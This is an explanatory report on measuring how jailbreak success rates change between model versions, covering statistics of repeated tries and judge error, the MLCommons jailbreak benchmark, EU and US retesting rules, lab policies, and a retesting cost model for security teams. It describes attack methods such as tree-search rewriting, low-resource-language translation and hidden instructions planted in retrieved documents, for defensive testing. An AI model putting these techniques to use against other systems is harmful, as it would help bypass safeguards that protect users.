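Kübler and colleagues also recommend dropping test questions whose result is unlikely to change, because they add cost without helping the comparison. Dropping them would be risky in red-teaming. SecureBio's DNA-screening requests would have been an obvious choice to drop, yet they exposed the regression in GPT-6.2 Astra's first launch candidate.

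### A tiny p-value and a changed attacker

Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* reports 426 confirmed jailbreaks in 15,652 attempts on Claude Fable 5, and 1,282 in 15,652 on Fable 5.1. The gap is 5.47 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.26 points, so z is about 21. The p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if the true rates were equal, is about 10^−100. The attempts aren't fully independent, because each of the 7,826 requests was used in two attacks. But even if the second attack added no information, z would still be about 15.

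Chance can't explain a gap like that. But Franco used a newer attacker on Fable 5.1, so both the model and the attacker changed, as they did between the 3% and the 9% in the invented table. A small p-value doesn't distinguish a weaker model from a stronger attacker, and more attempts of the same kind wouldn't either. The missing run of the new attacker against Fable 5 would help separate the two explanations, and it would need only a few hundred requests if the difference is as large as it looks.

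### Asking the same question again

Models normally choose each word partly at random, so a prompt that fails once may succeed the next time. If it has a 2% chance of success on each independent try, the probability of at least one success in 50 tries is:

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured the effect of repetition on Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model from Meta. They sent it 50 harmful requests without any jailbreak, and a judge model scored how specific and convincing each answer was. The judge found no successes when they sent each request once, but the attack success rate rose to 50% when they sent each one 100 times in the same words.

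That figure may be too high, because some of the replies were incoherent or unrelated to the request. Choosing the most harmful-looking of 100 replies also gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies, 63% of requests would appear to succeed within 100 tries even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

The formula for repeated tries also assumes that every request has the same chance of success. An average of 2% could instead mean that 2% of requests always work and the rest never do, in which case 50 tries succeed no more often than one. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such differences in two Llama 2 models by changing the temperature, the setting for randomness. The ASR for a single try stayed at around 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the ASR over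 49 tries rose with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. Two snapshots could likewise have the same ASR for one try but very different ASRs for 50, so both are worth measuring.

If two tests allow different numbers of tries, the weaker attack can look stronger. In one test, Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that rewrote its prompts with a science-fiction template. The rewriting attack led by 32 percentage points when it could collect up to 25 replies per request and the template got only one. When both were limited to five replies, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. The researchers had also cut its separate searches from five to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

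Some jailbreaks work only occasionally. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found that attack success rates fell by up to 30 percentage points when a prompt had to succeed more than once. Testers can capture both reliable and occasional jailbreaks by collecting several replies to each prompt. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) collected ten replies per prompt, scored each from 0 to 1, and calculated both the average and the highest score. A prompt that gets one fully harmful reply and nine refusals has an average of 0.1 and a maximum of 1. The average helps testers judge how reliable an attack is, and the maximum helps them judge whether an attacker who keeps trying could succeed.

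Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all randomness, since rounding errors can alter a reply when the hardware, software or batch of requests changes. Kübler and colleagues cite a study in which such differences changed the accuracy of reasoning models by up to 9%.

Adaptive attacks vary more from run to run, so testers should repeat the whole attack several times on each version. If two versions are equally safe and a team runs the attack three times on each, there is a one in ten chance that all three scores for one version will be higher than all three for the other. With four runs each, the chance falls to one in 35. A team that compares only the overall scores of its runs therefore needs at least four runs per version to reach significance at the 5% level.

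### Correlated prompts

Testers often build a large test by combining a short list of requests with many attack templates. Angell and colleagues used 33 attack strategies on 313 requests, which makes 10,329 prompts. These aren't 10,329 independent trials, because a model that is willing to discuss one request will probably answer it under several templates. Statisticians often estimate the effective sample size with this formula:

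effective n = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the number of prompts per request, and ρ is the correlation between results for prompts from the same request. If ρ were 0.2, an invented value, the 10,329 prompts would give about as much information as 1,400 independent ones. If all the prompts for a request always gave the same result, they would give only as much information as 313 independent ones.

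Results can also be correlated across requests that use the same template, since one fix may block them all. Adding new requests therefore usually improves a test more than rewording old ones. To calculate margins of error, a team can repeatedly resample whole requests, with all their variants, and measure how much the attack success rate varies.

The same problem weakens the rule of three. If a team words each of 30 requests ten ways and all 300 attempts fail, the true success rate for new requests could still be well above 1%.

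### Testing many categories at once

A team that compares two equally safe versions in 55 categories, the number of subcategories in Franco's study, should expect two or three differences that are significant at the 5% level by chance. If the categories are independent, the probability of at least one such difference is 1 − 0.95^55, or 94%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so a result in any of the 55 categories needs a p-value below 0.09% to count as significant. But this makes real changes harder to detect. Detecting a rise from 3% to 8% takes about 710 requests per version in each category instead of 320, and the largest of Franco's subcategories has only 599.

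It is usually more practical to pick a few categories beforehand, such as fraud for a bank, and give them enough requests for a proper test. The team can treat a jump in any other category as a lead and retest it with new requests. Jumps that a team picks out for their size tend to shrink in the second test because luck probably contributed to them.

### When the judge is wrong

A judge's mistakes can make a change look larger or smaller than it is. Nguyen and colleagues tested three small models with an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted the attack as successful in 96.0% of cases, but the judge that scored how specific and convincing an answer was counted only 2.7%. One reason for the gap was that a model often just translated the request back into English, so its answer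 contained neither a refusal nor any help.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six widely used automated judges with human labels on two sets of replies. The most accurate judge, JADES, wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes in the first set and 3.9% in the second. The team behind JADES also created the first set, which may have favoured it, but JADES was also the most accurate on the second. On that second set, JailbreakBench's judge agreed with the human labels on 85.5% of replies, but more than a third of the attacks it marked as successful had failed.

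Even a small share of false alarms matters when successful attacks are rare. The expected result of a test is:

measured ASR = share of real successes caught × true ASR + share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − true ASR)

Suppose a judge catches 90% of real successes and, like JADES on the first set, wrongly flags 5.8% of failures. If the true ASR rises from 3% to 8%, the measured ASR rises from about 8.3% to 12.5%, an increase of only half when the true rate has nearly tripled. The distortion is probably smaller for a well-defended model, because most of its replies are plain refusals, which are easier to grade.

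Using the same judge for both versions doesn't guarantee that its errors cancel out. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with the same true ASR of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so one system scores 46% and the other 60%. This could easily happen with two versions of a model if the new one refuses in a different style. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a case in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models.

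Testers can check for this by having people grade a random sample of replies from each version, including some that the judge didn't flag. The sample has to be fairly large. If people read 300 unflagged replies and find no jailbreaks, the judge could still be missing them in about 1% of unflagged replies. For a model with a measured ASR of 3%, that would make the true ASR about a third higher than measured.

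The team also has to decide whether an incorrect answer to a harmful request counts as a success. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) collected 154 replies in which models gave deliberately false but harmful-looking answers. Five judging methods counted between 57% and 96% of them as successful jailbreaks. Wu and colleagues also sampled replies that earlier work had labelled as successes and used web searches to check the steps in them. They rejected between 22% and 51% of the sampled replies on three of four benchmarks.

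Their standard suits a team that wants to know whether attackers can get working instructions. A team that wants to know whether the model follows its rules should also count false answers, since the model should have refused. The choice can reverse the result of a comparison. A new version that refuses less often but gives more wrong answers could look worse if testers count every answer and better if they count only the working ones.

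### What the MLCommons benchmark fixes

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, addressed several of these problems in its jailbreak benchmark of October 2026. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of eight open-weight models with 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. Each model receives every request once in plain form and again inside known jailbreaks, with the same settings and automated judge. MLCommons reports results for 11 attacks and excluded a twelfth because the judge couldn't assess it properly.

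The plain requests give each model its own baseline. On average, 11.08% of replies to plain requests were unsafe, compared with 18.65% of replies under attack. MLCommons calls the difference, here 7.57 percentage points, the resilience gap. Without the baseline, a reader might attribute the whole 18.65% to the attacks.

The benchmark also uses a written standard of harm from MLCommons' general safety tests. The judge scores separately whether a reply treats the harm as acceptable and how much practical help it gives, so a reply that opens with a refusal and then supplies the instructions still counts as unsafe. MLCommons keeps the attack prompts secret so that developers can't train their models on them.

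Judge error remains a serious problem. On replies that people had labelled, the judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These rates can't apply to the whole benchmark, because if the judge flagged 37.9% of all safe replies, no average could be much below 38%. The labelled replies must be a different and probably harder mix, so readers can't use the published error rates to correct the scores. One person labelled most of these replies, after nine reviewers had checked how well they agreed on the first 40.

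Keeping the judge constant doesn't solve this, because replies to jailbreaks are harder to grade than replies to plain requests. If the judge wrongly flags more of them, part of the resilience gap is judge error. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. The models may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand them, or the judge may have failed to decode their replies. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell which.

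The samples are also small. The baseline rate of 1.56% for violent crimes is three unsafe replies out of 192. The attack tests use more prompts, but these reuse the same 24 requests for each kind of harm, so their results are correlated. MLCommons publishes no margins of error, so it withholds each model's results for particular kinds of harm. The benchmark covers only single prompts, not adaptive attacks, longer conversations or agents with tools.

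A security team can copy the paired design, but it can use the published scores to tell whether a new model version is safer than the old one only if MLCommons has tested both in the same way. The average resilience gap was 19.8 points in version 0.5 of the benchmark and 7.57 in version 1.0, but the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed between the two releases. The three smaller models in version 1.0 had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the version 0.5 average.

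## What must be tested again under laws and company policies?

The main EU and US rules for frontier AI and the leading labs' own policies don't require developers to repeat their adversarial tests after every update. A new flagship model normally needs a new assessment. A smaller update usually needs one only if the change is significant, and in most cases the developer decides whether it is. The rules also focus on the most serious dangers, such as biological weapons, so a model could become much easier to misuse for fraud without clearly triggering any of them.

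### The triggers

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out the detailed rules in the EU. Developers can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have done so. In the US, California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026. The labs also have their own rules, including Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

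| Rule | Event | Duty | Deadline | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | The developer has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds | New risk assessment and updated model report | Before release, if the developer made the change on purpose | Summary if needed to reduce risk, with an exception for "similarly safe or safer" models |
| EU Code | Six months pass, for a developer's most capable models | Updated model report, with some exceptions | Every six months | As above |
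| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | New or substantially modified frontier model | Transparency report, in which large developers summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk | Before or at deployment | On the developer's website |
| SB 315 | A year passes, from 2028 | Independent audit of a large developer's compliance | Annual | Summary and redacted audit report |
| Anthropic | Public launch of a significantly more capable model | Analysis of that model's risks | At launch | Yes |
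| Anthropic | Regular schedule | Risk Report on all public models | Every three to six months | Redacted version |
| OpenAI | New frontier model, or a change that existing reports don't cover | Capability tests, plus safeguards if the model reaches a danger threshold | Before deployment | Results for major deployments |

### "Similarly safe" models in the EU

Under the Code, further training, new tools or more computing power per answer can undermine a developer's earlier case for a model's safety. If that happens, the developer must assess the risks again, including how easily users could get around the safeguards. It must send any update to the model report to the EU's AI Office within five business days of confirming the update.

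A developer doesn't have to bring in independent outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to one that has already gone through the process, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Similarity depends on comparable benchmark scores and other characteristics, such as the model's architecture. Developers rarely have that information about a rival's model, so the exemption mostly helps a company whose new model closely resembles its own last one, as most point releases do.

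The developer must also not know of any difference in behaviour or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk. But capability benchmarks won't reveal a loss of refusals like the one SecureBio found in the first candidate for GPT-6.2 Astra.

### "Substantially modified" in the US

The three state laws use almost the same words to describe what triggers a new transparency report, but none sets a numerical threshold for a substantial modification. New York makes large developers explain in their published frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to require disclosures, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California has a similar requirement.

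A developer therefore writes and applies its own definition. But a large developer must also comply with the framework it publishes, according to the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, so a regulator could challenge one that ignored its own criteria. It would be harder to challenge a developer that had chosen lax criteria. New York may set stricter requirements later, since the state office in charge of the RAISE Act can adopt rules to implement it, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

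Even a clearly substantial modification doesn't automatically require a jailbreak test. The developer must report only the assessments of catastrophic risk that it carried out under its own framework. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives California's threshold as harm to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. Most of the weaknesses Franco found in Claude Fable 5.1, such as help with white-collar crime, would probably fall below that threshold.

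Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits. The audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the auditor checks compliance with the law and assesses the company's internal controls. An auditor could therefore ask why a developer classed a point release as minor, but doesn't have to run adversarial tests on the model. At the pace of early 2026, a lab would also launch about a dozen flagships between audits.

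### What the labs have promised

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with gains in efficiency, or after six months of accumulated improvements in post-training. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, requires a separate analysis at launch only if Anthropic judges the model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The analysis covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by the model itself and automated AI research.

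Anthropic can wait until the next Risk Report to cover other models, and it may assess similar models together if it justifies the grouping. Each report describes the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a model launched just after that date might not appear in a report for about seven months, though Anthropic would normally publish its system card at launch.

Anthropic also promises to keep its filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as the first version, and to keep looking for jailbreaks through red-teaming and bug bounties. That promise applies between reports. If Anthropic replaces a biology filter, it can hardly know whether the new one is as robust without attacking it.

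OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release publicly. It covers a smaller update only if the update brings an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability, or if a change in how people can use the model means the existing reports no longer apply. In unclear cases, an internal Safety Advisory Group decides. OpenAI can reuse safeguards from earlier models, and expects most releases to need little new stress-testing. It promises to review safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working.

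This version dates from April 2025, and OpenAI is replacing it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Its practice may already be stricter than the April 2025 version. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes evaluations of both the model and its safeguards at each stage, with a safety review before the model can advance. It gives GPT-6.1 Astra, a point release, as an example of a model that OpenAI held back.

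Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also relies on a judgement about capability. The September 2025 version calls for a risk assessment when Google first releases a frontier model publicly. A later version of the model needs another assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

### One point release under each rule

Suppose a developer updates model 5 to 5.1. The new version scores slightly higher on most benchmarks, and the developer has trained it to refuse fewer legitimate questions about biology and computer security.

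The EU Code comes closest to requiring a new adversarial test. The small rise in capability probably wouldn't matter by itself, but the developer has deliberately changed how the model refuses requests in two high-risk subjects. The developer can keep its earlier assessment only if it has good reason to think this change doesn't materially increase the risk. The obvious way to find out would be to attack both versions, although the developer could try to use benchmarks and the design of its filters to argue that the risk hasn't materially increased.

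Under the state laws, what must be tested again depends on how the developer defines a substantial modification. If the definition covers only new abilities or extra training compute, version 5.1 needs no new report. If it also covers changes to safeguards, the developer has to publish a report, and the developer's framework determines whether that report includes new attacks.

Anthropic's policy wouldn't require a separate risk analysis, because 5.1 is only slightly more capable. But Anthropic's promise about biology filters would still apply if the update changed those filters. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group could treat 5.1 either as a new frontier model, which needs capability tests, or as a small update, which the existing reports might cover. Google's framework probably wouldn't require a new assessment to replace the earlier one.

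In practice a lab may do more than these minimums. OpenAI gave SecureBio 19 days with GPT-6.2 Astra before launch, even though the model was a point release.

### If a rival releases first

OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that its own change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when it appeared.

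The clause doesn't allow OpenAI to skip or shorten its tests. It would also be hard to use when labs release models close together, because OpenAI would have to confirm that a rival's safeguards are weaker by studying a model that had come out perhaps a week earlier. A few successful jailbreaks wouldn't be enough to prove this. The greater danger is that a rival's launch makes a lab less careful in the many decisions that the policy leaves to its judgement.

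Anthropic's commitments apply to models that could fully automate its AI research or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a rival's launch could end its duty to wait. With three labs launching flagships within ten days, Anthropic would rarely have clear evidence of such a lead.

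By contrast, a second commitment applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a good case that those models are safe. Anthropic then promises to match or exceed their protection, and to delay until it can. It may also argue that its own model adds little to the risk that other developers already create. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that if this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the Risk Report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company.

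Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework was less specific. It warned that Google's adoption of the framework's protections might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

### Companies that build on a model

Suppose a bank builds a customer-service agent on Claude Fable 5.2, with its own system prompt and access to account records. Anthropic has tested Fable, but not the bank's agent. The RAISE Act doesn't require the bank to test the agent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models aren't frontier developers under the law.

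The bank could even fine-tune the model, which can weaken its refusals, without taking on the developer's duties in the EU. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies another company's model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and ordinary fine-tuning uses far less.

The frontier AI laws don't require anyone to test whether a customer could trick the bank's agent into revealing another customer's balance, though banking or data-protection rules may require the bank to manage such risks. The developer's transparency report won't show whether this is possible, because it covers catastrophic risks and the developer's own configuration.

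### Should small updates get lighter treatment?

The best argument for lighter testing is that thorough tests use up testers' limited time. If Anthropic kept releasing flagships at its early 2026 pace, testing each one for the EU Code's 20 business days would keep one team busy all year.

Frequent deadlines can also make tests worse. Anthropic originally required a comprehensive assessment every three months and found that this pushed its teams to repeat evaluations instead of improving them. It finished one round three days late because staff wanted to get better results from the model. OpenAI addressed this problem in 2025 by running automated tests on each model its framework covers and using slower expert studies to check that those tests still work.

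A rule that requires extensive re-testing could also delay fixes. If a developer had to test for four weeks before shipping a fix for a known jailbreak, attackers could keep using the jailbreak during that time.

A retesting trigger based on capability would miss a small update that seriously weakens a model's refusals, as Fable 5.1 may have done. If the trigger is a significant change in risk, the developer may not know that a change is significant until somebody has run the test. The developer also has a commercial reason to call an update minor, especially just after a rival's launch.

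Small improvements can also add up. If each of ten updates makes a model 5% better at a dangerous task, the last version is 63% better than the original. Anthropic compares a new model with all those it has already analysed publicly, including in system cards, so each update can raise the baseline for the next. Its regular Risk Reports and the EU's six-monthly updates reduce this problem, but these reports and updates may come months after a model's release.

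The argument for testing small updates less is convincing for long capability studies but much weaker for jailbreak tests. Sending a few hundred requests to both versions would reveal a large drop in refusals, and automated tools can do most of this work in about a day. A developer could reasonably keep an old capability assessment after a small update and still run jailbreak tests on the final snapshot before release.

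## When should a security team test again?

A company that builds products on other developers' models should test again whenever something changes that could help an attacker, and also at a fixed interval in case it missed a change. Small tests are cheap enough to run after almost every change, and the company can save the expensive ones for systems where a successful attack would do serious damage.

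The frontier AI laws let companies decide when to test again. However, the *SAFE-AI Full Report* from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, says that most organisations adopt models with "little or no method of determining the risks".

### Events that call for a new test

| Event | How the team finds out | First response |
|---|---|---|
| New snapshot that the company wants to use | Provider's changelog | Quick check, then larger tests before wide use |
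| Provider redirects an alias | Changelog, or the model name returned with each reply | Quick check the same day, adaptive test within days |
| Provider changes a filter or announces a fix | Changelog | Quick check |
| New tool, permission, document source or system prompt | The company's own change process | Adaptive test of that part before it goes live |
| Somebody publishes an attack | Security news, research papers | Try it, with variations, within a day |
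| Incident or near miss | Logs, complaints | Limit the damage, then reproduce the attack within hours |
| Retirement notice | Email from the provider | Book a full campaign well before the date |
| None of these for several weeks | Calendar | Adaptive test |

Testing is more urgent when a provider redirects an alias than when it releases a new snapshot, because the redirect moves the company's users to the new version before anyone at the company has tested it. If the company uses a fixed model name, the team can test the new version before switching.

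NHI Management Group, an industry group focused on the security of software accounts, also recommends testing after changes instead of on a fixed schedule. It lists changes such as a replaced model, an edited prompt template, a new collection of documents and different permissions. It advises teams to ask whether they have tested the current agent since its last material change, which is better than asking whether anyone has ever tested the model.

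A provider's announcement that it has fixed a jailbreak is another reason to test. OpenAI said it had dealt with AISI's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 before launch, but AISI couldn't run the tests needed to verify the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI's other outside testers reportedly confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak, so the fix may well have worked. A customer who has reported a jailbreak can check the fix in an hour or two by replaying the attack and a few variations.

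Some model changes are unannounced. A team can notice them by sending the same 20 borderline requests every day and counting how many the model refuses, which costs about a dollar a day at the prices used below. Twenty requests will reveal only a large shift, and chance or the date in the prompt can cause a small one, so the team should do a quick check before raising an alarm.

### Three levels of testing

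| | Quick check | Adaptive test | Full campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Hours | Two to three days | A week |
| Contents | Known failures, reworded requests, harmless requests | Attackers that respond to refusals, aimed at the riskiest uses | Every use and every route of attack, with human experts |
| Rough cost | $550 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Who decides | Engineer in charge of the system | Head of security and the system's business owner | Executive who answers for the losses, with legal advice |
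| What blocks the change | A serious old failure works again | A confirmed attack does serious harm, or the success rate is clearly above the old version's | Any serious finding without a fix, or an important route that nobody tested |

The cost estimates assume a tester costs $800 a day and the model costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the same prices as Claude Fable 5.2. If prompts average 1,500 tokens and replies average 1,000, including reasoning, each exchange costs 5.2 cents. Agents that read long documents could easily use ten times as many tokens.

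For the quick check, the team might replay 200 stored attacks five times each, then send 300 newly reworded requests and 100 harmless ones. Sending all 1,400 prompts to both the old and new versions costs about $150, and half a day of an engineer's time costs $400. One-shot persuasion, which takes a single prompt per request, did almost as well as tree search against Claude Fable 5.1, so the reworded requests are worth including. The harmless requests show whether the new version refuses things it shouldn't.

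The quick check can also cover the software around the model. *AI security testing*, from the software security nonprofit OWASP's AI Exchange project, recommends sending forged tool requests to the system that controls access, without going through the model. If the only rule against deleting a customer's record is a sentence in the system prompt, an attacker who gets past the model can delete the record. This test produces the same result every time, so the team doesn't need statistics to interpret it.

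The adaptive test costs more because it needs more prompts and more people. In Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tree search ran for three steps, wrote three new prompts from each branch and kept at most four branches. A search that starts from one prompt therefore sends at most 3 + 9 + 12 = 24 prompts per request. With 320 requests, enough to detect a rise from 3% to 8%, testing both versions costs about $800. Five person-days and the judge bring the total to about $5,000.

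A team with less money can stop each search after the first step, which takes three prompts instead of 24. It would find a little over half as many jailbreaks, since the first step produced 364 of the 670 tree-search successes that Franco counted by step on Fable 5.1.

Automated attacks need a spending limit. Franco's repeated-rewriting attack sends up to 12 × 8 = 96 prompts per request, or about 750,000 for all 7,826 requests. At 5.2 cents per prompt, testing one model could cost $39,000. Franco abandoned this attack on Fable 5.1 after running out of credit during the first attempt.

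A full campaign costs $16,000 for a team of four working for a week, plus nearly $4,000 to run 1,500 requests under tree search on both versions. It should include long conversations, because a model that refuses on the first turn may comply by the tenth. It should also test the people who approve an agent's actions. The AI Exchange suggests checking whether false urgency, confusing messages or fatigue leads them to approve something they would normally reject.

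The people who decide whether to release a change should write down which test results would block it before they see any, or the pressure to launch will influence where they set the limit. The OWASP AI Exchange advises them to assume that attackers know every attack in the test, and not to dismiss a very harmful result just because it was rare. An attack that empties a customer's account should block a release even if it works only once in 500 tries, while one that makes the model swear in 5% of tries may not need to.

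Legal staff should help decide when to test again because the company may have to pay for what its model tells people. Promptfoo, which sells testing software, gives the example of Air Canada in *OWASP Red Teaming*. The airline was held liable for its chatbot's advice to a customer.

### Why a list of old attacks is not enough

A team that only replays stored attacks will overestimate how safe a new version is, as Mitra's replays on the Gemma models showed. Replaying the same attacks more often doesn't help, because they miss the same weaknesses every time.

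A stored list of attacks also won't cover a tool that the company connected last week. The AI Exchange recommends starting from an up-to-date public collection, then adapting the attacks to the system and its likely victims. Getting a chatbot to name a price is harmless in most settings, but a car dealer might have to honour that price. Teams can drop attacks whose results they would accept, but should keep them on file in case the system's role changes.

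For a system that searches documents, testers should put a hidden instruction in a real file and let the system process the file normally. Pasting the instruction into the prompt skips the filters and the search step, so the test could overstate or understate the risk. Some of the planted files should rank low for the likely queries, because search systems sometimes retrieve unexpected documents.

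Each attack that succeeds in the adaptive tests then goes onto the stored list. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to OWASP's new red-teaming manual, says the manual recommends adding confirmed attacks to the automatic tests that run whenever developers change their software, and giving the monitoring team a way to detect each one.

### How long to wait when nothing seems to change

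Even a careful team will miss some changes, so it needs a maximum interval between adaptive tests. Testing too often wastes money, and testing too seldom leaves weaknesses open. Suppose that:

- each test costs *c* dollars;
- harmful changes arrive at a rate of *r* per day;
- each one costs *L* dollars a day until a test finds it;
- the team tests every *T* days.

Testing then costs c/T a day. A harmful change that arrives at a random moment goes unnoticed for T/2 days on average and does L × T/2 dollars of damage. Adding the two gives:

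cost per day = c/T + r × L × T/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest when its slope, −c/T² + rL/2, is zero:

T = √(2c ÷ (rL))

Take an adaptive test that costs $5,000, one harmful change every 60 days and damage of $400 a day. The $400 could come from ten serious attacks a day on a system where a bad update has raised the success rate from 3% to 8%. That adds half a successful attack a day, at $800 each. The best interval is then:

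T = √(2 × 5,000 × 60 ÷ 400) = √1,500 ≈ 39 days

| Interval | Testing, per day | Damage, per day | Total, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | $250 | $67 | $317 |
| 30 days | $167 | $100 | $267 |
| 39 days | $128 | $130 | $258 |
| 60 days | $83 | $200 | $283 |
| 90 days | $56 | $300 | $356 |
| 365 days | $14 | $1,217 | $1,230 |

Total cost changes little near the optimal interval, which helps because nobody knows *r* or *L* precisely. Testing monthly costs 3% more than the optimum and testing every two months costs 10% more, but testing annually costs nearly five times as much. A team can estimate *r* from the number of harmful changes it found last year. If it sets *L* at a quarter of its true value, its interval will be twice as long as it should be and its total cost will be 25% higher.

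Calendar tests only have to catch the harmful changes that the triggers miss. If the triggers catch two out of three, the others arrive once every 180 days and the best interval between calendar tests rises to 67 days. The combined cost of calendar tests and undetected damage then falls from $258 to $149 a day. That saves about $40,000 a year, enough to pay for more than 70 quick checks.

The formula assumes that every test finds every harmful change. If each test has a 50% chance of finding a given change, the resulting weakness stays open for an average of 1.5 intervals instead of half an interval, and the best interval drops to 22 days. These figures hold only if each test uses new attacks or new testers, so that earlier misses don't affect its chance of success.

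The calculation also assumes that repairs are instant. If a fix takes a week, each harmful change does another $2,800 of damage. Testing more often can't reduce that damage, but quickly returning to the previous version can. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list the lack of a way to roll back as a typical weakness of deployed systems.

Losses may also be uneven. An expected loss of $400 a day could mean losing $400 every day, or a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of losing $400,000. The formula gives the same interval for both, but a company that couldn't survive the large loss should test more often or remove the permission that makes it possible. If somebody publishes a working attack, *L* might rise tenfold overnight, which would shorten the best interval to 12 days. The team should then test at once rather than wait 12 days, because the formula applies only to changes whose timing nobody knows.

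### Eight releases and one team

TecAdmin lists eight releases between 9 and 18 November 2026: Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max. A team that can run one full campaign a week would need eight weeks to test them all. At the pace of early 2026, the main labs would release about seven more flagships in that time.

A team therefore has to ignore most new models. Stathopoulos and Smith (2026) argue in *This Week in AI* that organisations need to test models against their own work. By that standard, a team shouldn't test a model that none of the company's systems will use.

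Take an invented insurer with five AI systems:

| System | Current model | Reason to change | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer agent, can edit policy records | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic retires it on 30 November | Full campaign on Claude Sonnet 5.5, 9 to 13 November |
| Search of internal documents | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google reroutes requests to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on 1 December | Full campaign on Gemini 4 Hydrogen, 16 to 20 November |
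| Sorting of support emails | GPT-5 | OpenAI shuts it down on 11 December | Adaptive test of GPT-6.2 Sol, from 30 November |
| Coding assistant, can run commands | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra is 20% cheaper | Small pilot, then full campaign from 7 December |
| Contract review | Claude Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 is 20% cheaper | Stay on Fable 5.1, with a quick check of Fable 5.2 |

The insurer runs its first full campaign on Claude Sonnet 5.5, which came out in September. It tests the new flagships later because it can keep its coding assistant and contract review on their current models, but it has to move its customer agent off Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic is retiring. The customer agent also talks to strangers and can change records, so a successful attack on it could do a lot of damage. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice, so the insurer knew about the retirement by 1 October and would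 ideally have run this campaign then.

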